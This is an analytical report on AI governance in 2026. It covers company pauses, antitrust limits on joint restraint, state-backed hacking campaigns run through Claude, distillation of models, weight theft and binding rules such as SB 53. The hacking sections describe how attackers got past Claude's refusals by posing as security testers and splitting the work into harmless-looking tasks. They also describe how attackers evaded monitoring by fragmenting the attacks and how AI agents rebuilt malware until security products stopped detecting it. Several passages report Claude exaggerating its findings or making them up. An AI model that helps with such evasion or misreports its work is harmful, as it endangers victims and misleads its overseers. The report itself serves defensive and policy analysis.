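These decisions count against the simplest version of the game, in which a company never stops unless its rivals or the law make it. Eleven days without frontier training is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race. But OpenAI stopped after a failure of its own, during a public scandal over an earlier one, when continuing might have hurt it more than stopping. Staff pressure may also have contributed, since 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. And the pause was short enough for OpenAI to launch GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks after it ended.

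The pause is therefore good evidence that a company will stop to fix a fault it has noticed, but weaker evidence that it would wait for months over a danger that had not yet embarrassed it while competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic's embargo on Mythos Preview was closer to that kind of wait, although Anthropic also expected competitors to catch up within a year.

### Can competitors agree to wait?

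Companies could delay releases together so that none loses ground to its rivals, but American competition law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Even an agreement to delay for safety can resemble a cartel, because it leaves customers with less choice in the meantime.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Supporting the same policy in public is not in itself an agreement, and companies may reach similar views separately. But even a weak case is expensive to defend, so executives have a reason to avoid the conversations that joint restraint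 would require.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, because the legal risk depends on what the companies discuss. Sharing a jailbreak or a testing method restricts nobody's sales, but an agreement not to release models before a set date plainly does. OpenAI's pause avoided this risk because the company acted alone, but the game suggests that restraint by one company is also the hardest kind to sustain.

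In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Large companies could use an exemption to protect prices or keep out newcomers under the pretext of safety. But guidance does not stop private parties, such as the subscribers, from suing. It would probably be enough for exchanging safety findings, but for a joint delay, companies would be much safer following a legal requirement than an agreement among themselves.

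### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read what a company publishes, compare versions of its framework, and test the model it sells. Only people the company lets in can see what happens inside it, and the terms of access have varied even within a single company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

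METR saw much more for its study of Anthropic's research speed, including internal training data and scores for unreleased models. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, and publishing the evidence might well have intensified the race. But readers have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot repeat its analysis.

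Better technology would solve only part of the problem. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict how models run, and found that 15 could use technology already in commercial use. But they worked only if the company running the model cooperated and its users were not too capable.

The public knows about OpenAI's pause mainly from OpenAI itself. On 12 September, Altman promised to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees, which would let them check such a claim, but that promise was also voluntary. Competitors also have trouble checking. A company willing to delay if its rivals did cannot see whether they are delaying, and the rivals it has most reason to doubt may never give evaluators access.

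## What happens when state-backed hackers use a commercial AI model?

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its Claude models to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking.

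Anthropic had expected hackers to use AI more, but the speed of the change surprised the company. The case is therefore more a test of whether it could deter misuse than of whether it could foresee it.

The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they broke into a handful of them. Some news outlets wrongly reported that the hackers had breached all 30.

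The hackers chose the targets and built software that divided the work among several copies of Claude. The copies looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted stolen data for hours at a time, while a person stepped in for a few minutes to approve the next stage. Anthropic estimated from the pace and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, thought the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. But he also said the hardest part was building the software, which people did. The 80 to 90% figure describes running the attacks, so it overstates Claude's share of the whole effort.

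### Which measures worked, and how late

| Measure | Result | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Failed | From the start |
| Automated monitoring | Partly worked | Mid-September, with the campaign under way |
| Account bans | Ended the known use of Claude | Over the next ten days |
| Warnings to victims and authorities | Sent, with unknown effect | During the same ten days |
| Public report | Warned of the danger but gave few usable details | November |

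The hackers got past the model's refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks. A model can't easily check such a story, and refusing all security work would also hurt defenders, such as Anthropic's own investigators, who used Claude to analyse the evidence.

Monitoring eventually caught the campaign because the hackers kept going for so long. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, explained the delay to a House subcommittee in December 2025. He said the hackers had hidden their country of origin in a way that also split the attack into smaller pieces, which partly evaded automated detection, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. Anthropic has not said when the campaign began, so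 outsiders can't tell how long the hackers went unnoticed.

Anthropic then spent ten days establishing the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them, so some may have stayed active for part of that time. The bans also came too late to prevent the successful intrusions, and Anthropic found signs that the group had already passed its access to other teams. Only the victims could remove intruders from their networks, so warning them mattered at least as much as banning the accounts.

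One obstacle for the hackers was Claude's unreliability, which nobody had designed as a safeguard. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which slowed them down. Developers are trying hard to make their models more reliable, so defenders can't count on these errors for long.

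### A report without fingerprints

Investigators of a break-in usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses or malicious files that other organisations can use to check for the same intruder. Anthropic's 2025 report included none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it contained nothing defenders could act on and that the hackers' tools were all familiar. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had agreements with it.

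Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But she pointed out that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to intervene. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

The critics were right that evidence was missing. A hospital or small manufacturer outside the group Anthropic informed privately learned that the danger existed but not how to look for it. Beaumont's point that the tools were familiar is a weaker reason to dismiss the case. Lawfare argued that the innovation was the software that coordinated the tools, and that the campaign resembled a research project on using AI for espionage. Other attackers were soon using similar software, which supports Lawfare's view.

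### What changed by late 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and this time includes indicators. The most serious espionage case involved a Russia-linked group, GTG-20006. Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026) reports that Anthropic connected the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

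The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly government, military and defence bodies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, but did not breach them all. It stole email from at least eight organisations, a complete software kit for a military drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

Its AI agents monitored whether security products recognised its malicious software. If one did, the agents rebuilt the software until it was no longer detected. When defenders learn to recognise spies' tools, the spies normally have to make new ones. Anthropic concluded that AI had shifted this burden back onto the defenders, "at least in theory".

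Anthropic also described a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that targeted roughly 50 organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates in Hunan province. One of its automated projects identified more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month, and some of its work continued while the members were away. Anthropic called this espionage but did not say that a government directed it. The group concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which makes it harder to tell whom it served.

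People linked to the authorities in Mali, China and Iran used Claude for domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). In Mali, a single consultant built a data-collection system for the national security authorities. Such a user has even less reason to fear arrest than a foreign spy, because the local police serve the same government.

The refusals did stop some requests. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist switched to claims from anonymous sources.

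More kinds of attacker can now work this way, which is clearer than any change in the size of campaigns. Anthropic found that GTG-1002's method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from government services to lone activists, partly because anyone can download similar software. The cases don't show that campaigns grew larger. GTG-1002 had about 30 targets, and the two later groups had more than 20 and roughly 50. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, and Martin observed that Anthropic gave no overall figures for misuse.

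Google's reports show attackers' use of AI becoming more autonomous over 2026. In February, Google found attackers only beginning to show interest in building AI agents. By September, it had seen a criminal use several agents to build and launch a large theft of login details in less than six hours, according to CyberInsider. However, eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* noted that Google had still not seen an attack that ran from beginning to end without people.

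*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that studied newly published software fixes, worked out which flaws they repaired and attacked computers that had not yet installed them. Google reported the attack on 16 November, and its analysts believe it was the first to be fully automated with AI. The system's creators left comments in Russian, and most of the known targets were French websites, but Google did not link the hackers to any group or government. It also reported that a China-linked group was building an automated attack system, probably for espionage.

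Unlike GTG-1002, the system Google found did not need a person's approval between stages. This is an important advance, but Google did not disclose how many attacks succeeded. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) also reports that the new tools leave recognisable traces and that some of the attacks they write do not work. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said attackers were mostly exploiting known, unrepaired flaws "with much greater speed and scale". This speed makes the weeks between publishing a fix and installing it more dangerous.

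Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. The August count covers attackers with and without AI and only one month, so the rise may have causes other than AI.

One encouraging result was that Anthropic found none of the hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. Those safeguards may have kept the hackers away, or Anthropic may have missed hackers who hid their activity better.

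### When an attempt pays

Whether a government keeps trying depends on what it expects to gain and lose. Let *B* be the gain from a successful attempt, *C* the cost of making it, *p* the chance that somebody stops it, and *L* the loss to the attacker when that happens. An attempt pays, on average, if

(1 − *p*)*B* > *C* + *pL*

As an invented example, suppose that *B* is 100, *C* is 5 and defenders stop nine attempts in ten, so *p* is 0.9. The left side is then 0.1 × 100 = 10. If *L* is 1, the right side is 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9, so the attempts continue. If *L* is 20, the right side is 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23, so the attempts stop. The two sides are equal when *L* is about 5.6.

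Better safeguards could also reverse the result by raising *p*, but defenders would need to stop just over 94% of attempts if *L* is 1. Stopping 80% would be enough if *L* is 20.

An attacker that fails 90% of the time is still likely to succeed at least once if it can try many targets. Thirty independent attempts would bring three successes on average and a 96% chance of at least one. GTG-1002's results followed a similar pattern, although nobody knows how many of its failures Anthropic caused.

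AI makes deterrence harder by lowering *C*. Anthropic found that AI reduces the skill and labour an attacker needs but leaves the possible gains much the same. If *C* falls from 5 to 1 in the example, the loss needed to deter an attacker who fails nine times in ten rises from 5.6 to 10.

### Why a ban is a small loss

A state-backed group that loses an account can open another or use somebody else's. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign using only access keys stolen from AI customers, which made the activity look like the customers' own. A banned group keeps its staff, its software and whatever it has already stolen, though exposure may make its work less secret.

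A company can do little more than that. Only governments can arrest people, freeze a ministry's money, expel diplomats or threaten retaliation, so only they can make *L* large.

Even they may not be able to make it large enough. If *B* is 1,000 instead of 100 and the other numbers stay the same, *L* has to exceed about 105. A country at war may value an enemy's military secrets that highly, as Russia may value information about Ukrainian drones.

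Governments also have to know whom to punish. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it. Anthropic thinks this sign is no longer reliable, because AI lets students and lone activists run campaigns that once needed a team of specialists. A government that is unsure who attacked it will hesitate to retaliate, so attackers risk less.

The calculation also depends on hackers wanting to avoid being caught. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected Chinese state hackers to build their own system instead of using Claude. She suggested that they wanted Anthropic to expose them, as a message to Washington, in which case publicity would be a reward. But a group that wanted attention had little reason to disguise its location, so Lawfare's idea of a research project is more convincing. A ban might not trouble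 a group doing research much, because it would keep what it had learned.

### What bans still achieve

Defenders of bans argue that they make attacks harder and provide intelligence. Bans do make attacks a little harder, because the group has to find new accounts, and a ban in the middle of a campaign may spare the next target. But the group keeps the software that coordinates an attack and can connect it to another company's model.

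Amazon's experience with Midnight Blizzard is also discouraging, because disrupting the group did not deter it. Before Anthropic's case, Amazon had disrupted one of the group's campaigns against American government institutions, media outlets and universities, according to Litnarovych's *Amazon Blocks Kremlin Cyberattack*. The group carried on, although it might have done more without the disruption.

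The better argument is that companies can learn from the hackers they catch. Anthropic improved its detection after GTG-1002, and Google used what it learned from the accounts it disabled to strengthen its safeguards, according to SecurityBrief US. A company that watches an account a little longer before banning it may learn more, but also gives the hackers more time to do harm.

Publishing indicators also helps people outside a company's own service. The indicators are less useful against a group like GTG-20006, whose agents rebuild any tool that security products detect, but old indicators can still help an organisation discover that somebody broke in months ago.

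Nothing obliges a company to publish cases of misuse, and one that does risks bad publicity for its own product. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google and was formerly a Russia director at the US National Security Council, said that the public knew about the Claude cases only because Anthropic had investigated them. "If we don’t incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they’ll stop," he wrote. His concern is reasonable, because a company that never looks for misuse has none to report and may appear safer than one that does.

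### Each company sees its own service

Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could see only how the hackers used Claude. A careful group could split a campaign across several companies' models, so that each company saw only fairly ordinary work. If one company banned the group, the others would not know unless that company told them.

Investigators can learn far more when they combine their evidence. In July 2026 Microsoft published an account of how hackers were using hotel Wi-Fi to reach travellers' devices, and linked the hackers to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic had seen GTG-20006 use Claude in the same operation. Microsoft could describe what happened to the victims, while Anthropic could describe how the hackers had used AI and who else they were targeting. But Anthropic published its account two months after Microsoft did.

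Graham told Congress that companies need "good and quick and sensitive channels" to share such information with the government and one another, Axios reported. Faster sharing would make it harder for a banned group to start again with a competitor. But it would not reveal what hackers do with open-weight models on their own computers. The automated system that Google found in November already combined such models with commercial ones.

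## What can voluntary measures do about states that have their own models or weapons programmes?

A government can escape a company's monitoring and bans by building its own model, downloading someone else's, copying one by distillation, or stealing the weights. The developer can act only before the government has the model.

### Building or downloading a model

Building a model is the most expensive way for a state to get one, and few countries have the chips, electricity and engineers to do it near the frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million in computing time. That excludes salaries and earlier experiments, so a government starting from nothing would pay many times more. It would also have to accept a model that trails the best ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese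 models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. An American developer can do almost nothing about a foreign training run.

A state that downloads an open-weight model pays only for the hardware to run it. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. This estimate compares released models, so it understates the gap when a company holds back its best model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

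Armed forces are already using this route. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen procurement notices from China's military that year referred to DeepSeek's models. Anthropic also caught a user with links to Chinese research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences, who used Claude to build software for planning how to jam radars and suppress air defences. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The user also ran a second model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic banned the accounts but could not block the user's access to the second model.

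A developer can keep its model's weights private, or leave dangerous material out of the training data before publishing the weights. The second measure works better against a small group than against a state, which may have the missing data and the staff to train the model further.

### Copying a model by distillation

Companies routinely distil their own large models by training cheaper ones on their output. Distilling a competitor's model requires sending it a great many questions, usually through false accounts. Anthropic attributed campaigns of this kind against Claude to seven Chinese companies between February and September 2026, and counted the traffic for five of them.

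| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals are misleading because they cover different periods. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half Alibaba's rate. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect customers' conversations with American models.

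Nobody has published what the campaigns cost. At an assumed ten cents an exchange, Alibaba's would have cost about $15 million, though stolen payment cards and access keys may have reduced the actual cost. The copied model also lacks the original's safeguards. Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject.

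The companies mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the working it produces before an answer. Anthropic now shows only a summary of that reasoning, blocks traffic that looks like distillation, and asks customers who seem suspicious to prove their identity. These defences help, but they don't stop every attempt. One company tried more than 12,000 requests to see which would reveal the reasoning. The vast majority failed, but it built a larger campaign on the few that worked. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to another.

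In the most encouraging case, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable but gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to an older Claude model and an American competitor's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Strong safeguards at one company can therefore shift the copying to another. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use, but few companies can afford to withhold every model from the public.

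Outsiders cannot check these attributions, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic also did not measure how much each copied model improved. The seven companies are not government ministries, but their governments can use whatever they build.

Some officials were using Claude without knowing it. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as its own model's. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras to track a single person. DeepSeek also presented Claude's answers as its own model's, in response to requests involving data from a Russian defence agency. Both governments' data therefore ended up with an American company, which was lucky for Anthropic's investigators because no safety policy could have planned it.

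### Stealing the weights

A state that steals a model's weights gets an exact copy of the model without the cost or delay of training its own. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels according to the attackers each should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attackers | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
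| 2 | Professionals making an opportunistic attempt | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in a standard operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

Anthropic tightened its security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said the new measures should stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but it explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. This puts the measures roughly at level 3 on RAND's security scale, or a little below. Google DeepMind's framework recommends levels from the same scale for models with particular abilities, but doesn't claim that the company has reached them. RAND thought that no company could reach level 5, the highest, without government help.

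One useful defence against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights, as Anthropic does. Copying a terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second, but more than 11 days at one megabyte a second. The slower transfer gives the security team a fair chance of noticing the theft. The limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a storage device, so companies also need to restrict who can handle them.

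There appears to be no public case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights, though a competent thief would try to keep the theft secret. In the nearest example, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage in January 2026 for taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers.

### When a government receives the flaw

States can also turn coordinated disclosure to their own use, because a government with a hacking agency may exploit the flaws it learns about.

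Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their network products to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. Few vendors can fix a serious flaw in two days, so the ministry will often know about it while every user is still exposed. The rules also forbid sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. A 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced the reports onward to organisations that work with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. A foreign researcher who privately reports a flaw to a Chinese vendor may therefore also be informing Chinese intelligence.

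The United States does not generally take unrepaired flaws from vendors in this way. Its Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers flaws that federal agencies have found or bought. A board of officials weighs each flaw's value for spying against the danger to everyone who uses the product, with a stated preference for disclosure. In the 2023 financial year the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which it had kept secret after an earlier review, but it did not reveal how many it kept secret that year.

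The American process does less damage to private disclosure, because a vendor can receive a report without having to pass it on. But keeping flaws secret is also risky. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, then lost control of its tool for exploiting it. In 2017 North Korean hackers used that tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Companies that join the clearinghouse in the June 2026 order have to trust the NSA too.

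AI weakens the case for governments keeping software flaws secret. In 2017 RAND researchers estimated that outsiders would independently find about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year. At that rate, a government that kept 100 flaws would still have about 94 to itself a year later. If AI raised the rate to 50%, outsiders would have found half of them, and the government would have left its own citizens exposed for a much smaller advantage.

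Companies can at least choose who receives sensitive information. In 2025, hackers attacked Microsoft's SharePoint software around the time Microsoft released fixes for it. Microsoft investigated whether a partner in its early-warning programme had leaked details of the flaws. It then stopped sending sample attack code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those partners now get a written description when the fix is released, which leaves their customers less time to prepare.

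### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a much older test of promises that nobody can check. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and by the late 1980s the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

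Leading biologists voluntarily paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974. The following year they met at Asilomar in California, with Soviet scientists attending, to agree on safety precautions. People still often cite the meeting as an example of scientific self-restraint, but it dealt with accidents and left weapons off the agenda. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a senior figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had already urged the Soviet leadership to use the new genetics for weapons.

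Most of the researchers had little chance to object. Anthropic cites the account of Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992. He said that scientists learned only after promotion to an inner circle that the work was meant for offensive use, and that the others thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

Outsiders took a long time to find out about the Soviet biological weapons programme. When an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some respected Western scientists found plausible. The programme's first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

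Norms against these weapons still have some value. The United States abandoned its offensive programme in 1969, before the convention existed, and most countries have never built one. But neither the convention nor the scientists' code stopped a government that had decided to cheat and could hide the purpose of the work from its own staff. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

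Enforcement is still weak, according to Wheeler's *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025), and inspection would be hard anyway because weapons work uses much the same materials as medicine and farming. Sabra, Frieß and colleagues consulted 13 experts for *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (2026), and a stronger convention is one of its four main proposals.

### What AI adds for a state with laboratories

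A state with experts and laboratories needs different help than a group with neither. Sabra and colleagues distinguish chatbots, which lower the barriers for people with little expertise, from biological design tools, which extend what experts can make.

A rough calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose a weapons project must succeed at design, production and delivery, and a small group's chances at these stages are 5%, 10% and 20%. Its overall chance is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.1%. If AI triples the first two chances, the overall chance rises ninefold, to 0.9%. A state with chances of 90%, 90% and 80% starts at about 65%, and even perfect help with design and production would raise that only to 80%.

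These numbers are invented, and they depend on the weapon staying the same. A state might instead use AI to try to build a worse one. Wheeler mentions toxins that are more precisely targeted and pathogens more harmful than any in nature, but notes that toxins do not spread from person to person and that experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen.

So far, the public evidence mostly shows AI saving researchers time. Anthropic described five cases of biological research with possible military uses, several of them linked to state institutions. In one, Claude drafted a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour. In another, the company's filters restricted a researcher working on dangerous influenza viruses to its weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help. Anthropic named no countries and did not claim that any of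 the scientists intended harm.

Two researchers who worked on venoms and toxins met little resistance from Anthropic's filters, which Anthropic had built to keep novices away from known weapons. These researchers were experts studying new compounds that might equally become medicines. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users it had vetted. Vetting should keep out many impostors, but a state can give a weapons scientist a real university post and a real medical project, much as Biopreparat did.

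AI could also make a weapons programme easier to hide. The outside world learned about Biopreparat largely from people who had worked there. A programme that used AI for much of its scientific work would need fewer scientists, so there would be fewer people who might refuse to take part or defect.

### When a company refuses its own government

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next.

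On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree, or he would label it a supply chain risk. Congress created that category for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits, which would imply that the military needed the same company he was threatening to label a risk.

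Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. The formal label followed in early March. Anthropic replied that the law allowed only a much narrower ban, which could not cover contractors' work outside their Pentagon contracts.

The Pentagon mainly argued that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces operate within the law. Its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation. He also objected to a suggestion that officials could call the company to request an exception to one of its limits. A commander would understandably not want to make that call. Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal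 Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) supported every other lawful use for national security. The company offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and showed that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or switch off a model once it was installed.

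On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, although the Pentagon was free to buy AI from other companies. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of Anthropic from military contracts (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). That case concerned a separate procurement law, and the majority held that the Secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One of the three judges dissented. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court probably would.

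The fear of sabotage is the weaker part of the Pentagon's case. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than similar AI models, and the day after Hegseth signed the supply-risk label, Michael wrote to Anthropic about a contract that "we are very close here". But two of the appeal judges suggested at a hearing in May that an unpredictable model and a supplier the government distrusts might be enough to justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The argument about who should decide is stronger. It plainly justifies changing suppliers, but the judges disagree about whether it also justifies the label.

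Anthropic could withhold its consent, but it could not keep AI out of the uses it objected to. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The two limits existed only in a contract, so Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on military systems. It also told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A refusal like this restrains a government only if the other capable suppliers refuse too, and each of them gains a large customer by agreeing.

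In June the government intervened for the opposite reason, because it feared that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and on 12 June the Commerce Department prohibited Anthropic from providing either model to any foreign person without a licence (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Lawyers disputed whether export law applied to a model that never left American computers, but Anthropic shut both models down for everyone without waiting for a court to decide. Public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later.

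## What would binding rules on AI developers add?

The June shutdown showed that the American government can stop a frontier model without a law written for the purpose. An AI law could set out when and how officials may do so. It could also bind companies that never adopted voluntary measures, give outsiders a right to check developers' claims, require developers to report incidents, and punish developers that break the rules.

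Many campaigners want all of these powers. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, and for mandatory independent audits. They argued that when openness is voluntary, companies disclose only what they choose to. That is true, but some of these powers would do much more than others about a misuse that nobody has foreseen.

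### Which powers help with novel misuse

Binding rules cover developers that have made no voluntary commitments, and a large enough fine removes the advantage of rushing ahead of a rival. Wider coverage and fines get more companies to run the tests that careful companies already run, but they don't improve those tests.

Binding rules might add outside verification, which is useful because an outsider may try something the developer hasn't considered. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had agreed to this, whereas a law could give evaluators access that a company cannot refuse. However, an evaluator who only works through a fixed checklist will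 miss whatever the checklist omits.

A duty to report incidents is probably the most useful of these powers against novel misuse, because it lets one company's discovery warn the rest. Suppose hackers try the same new trick on five companies, and each company has an independent 20% chance of noticing it. If the companies share nothing, each has a 20% chance of learning about the trick. If they must report it and the regulator passes the warning on, all five learn about it when at least one notices, so each company's chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The real gain would be smaller if the companies used similar monitoring, because they would tend to miss the same things.

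Tests that continue after release can cover whatever the latest incidents revealed, and so can rules that an agency can update without a new law. Officials with the power to stop a model can use it against any danger that comes to light, including one missing from every threat model, though the power doesn't help them discover dangers.

### The laws in California, New York and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose what they do, so that the state can check. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later.

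SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a report when they release a new or substantially changed model. This makes a company's own promises enforceable, but the company still writes them and can weaken them, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

An early dispute showed how much SB 53 depends on the wording of developers' own frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. No developer, including OpenAI, appears to have been penalised under SB 53 so far.

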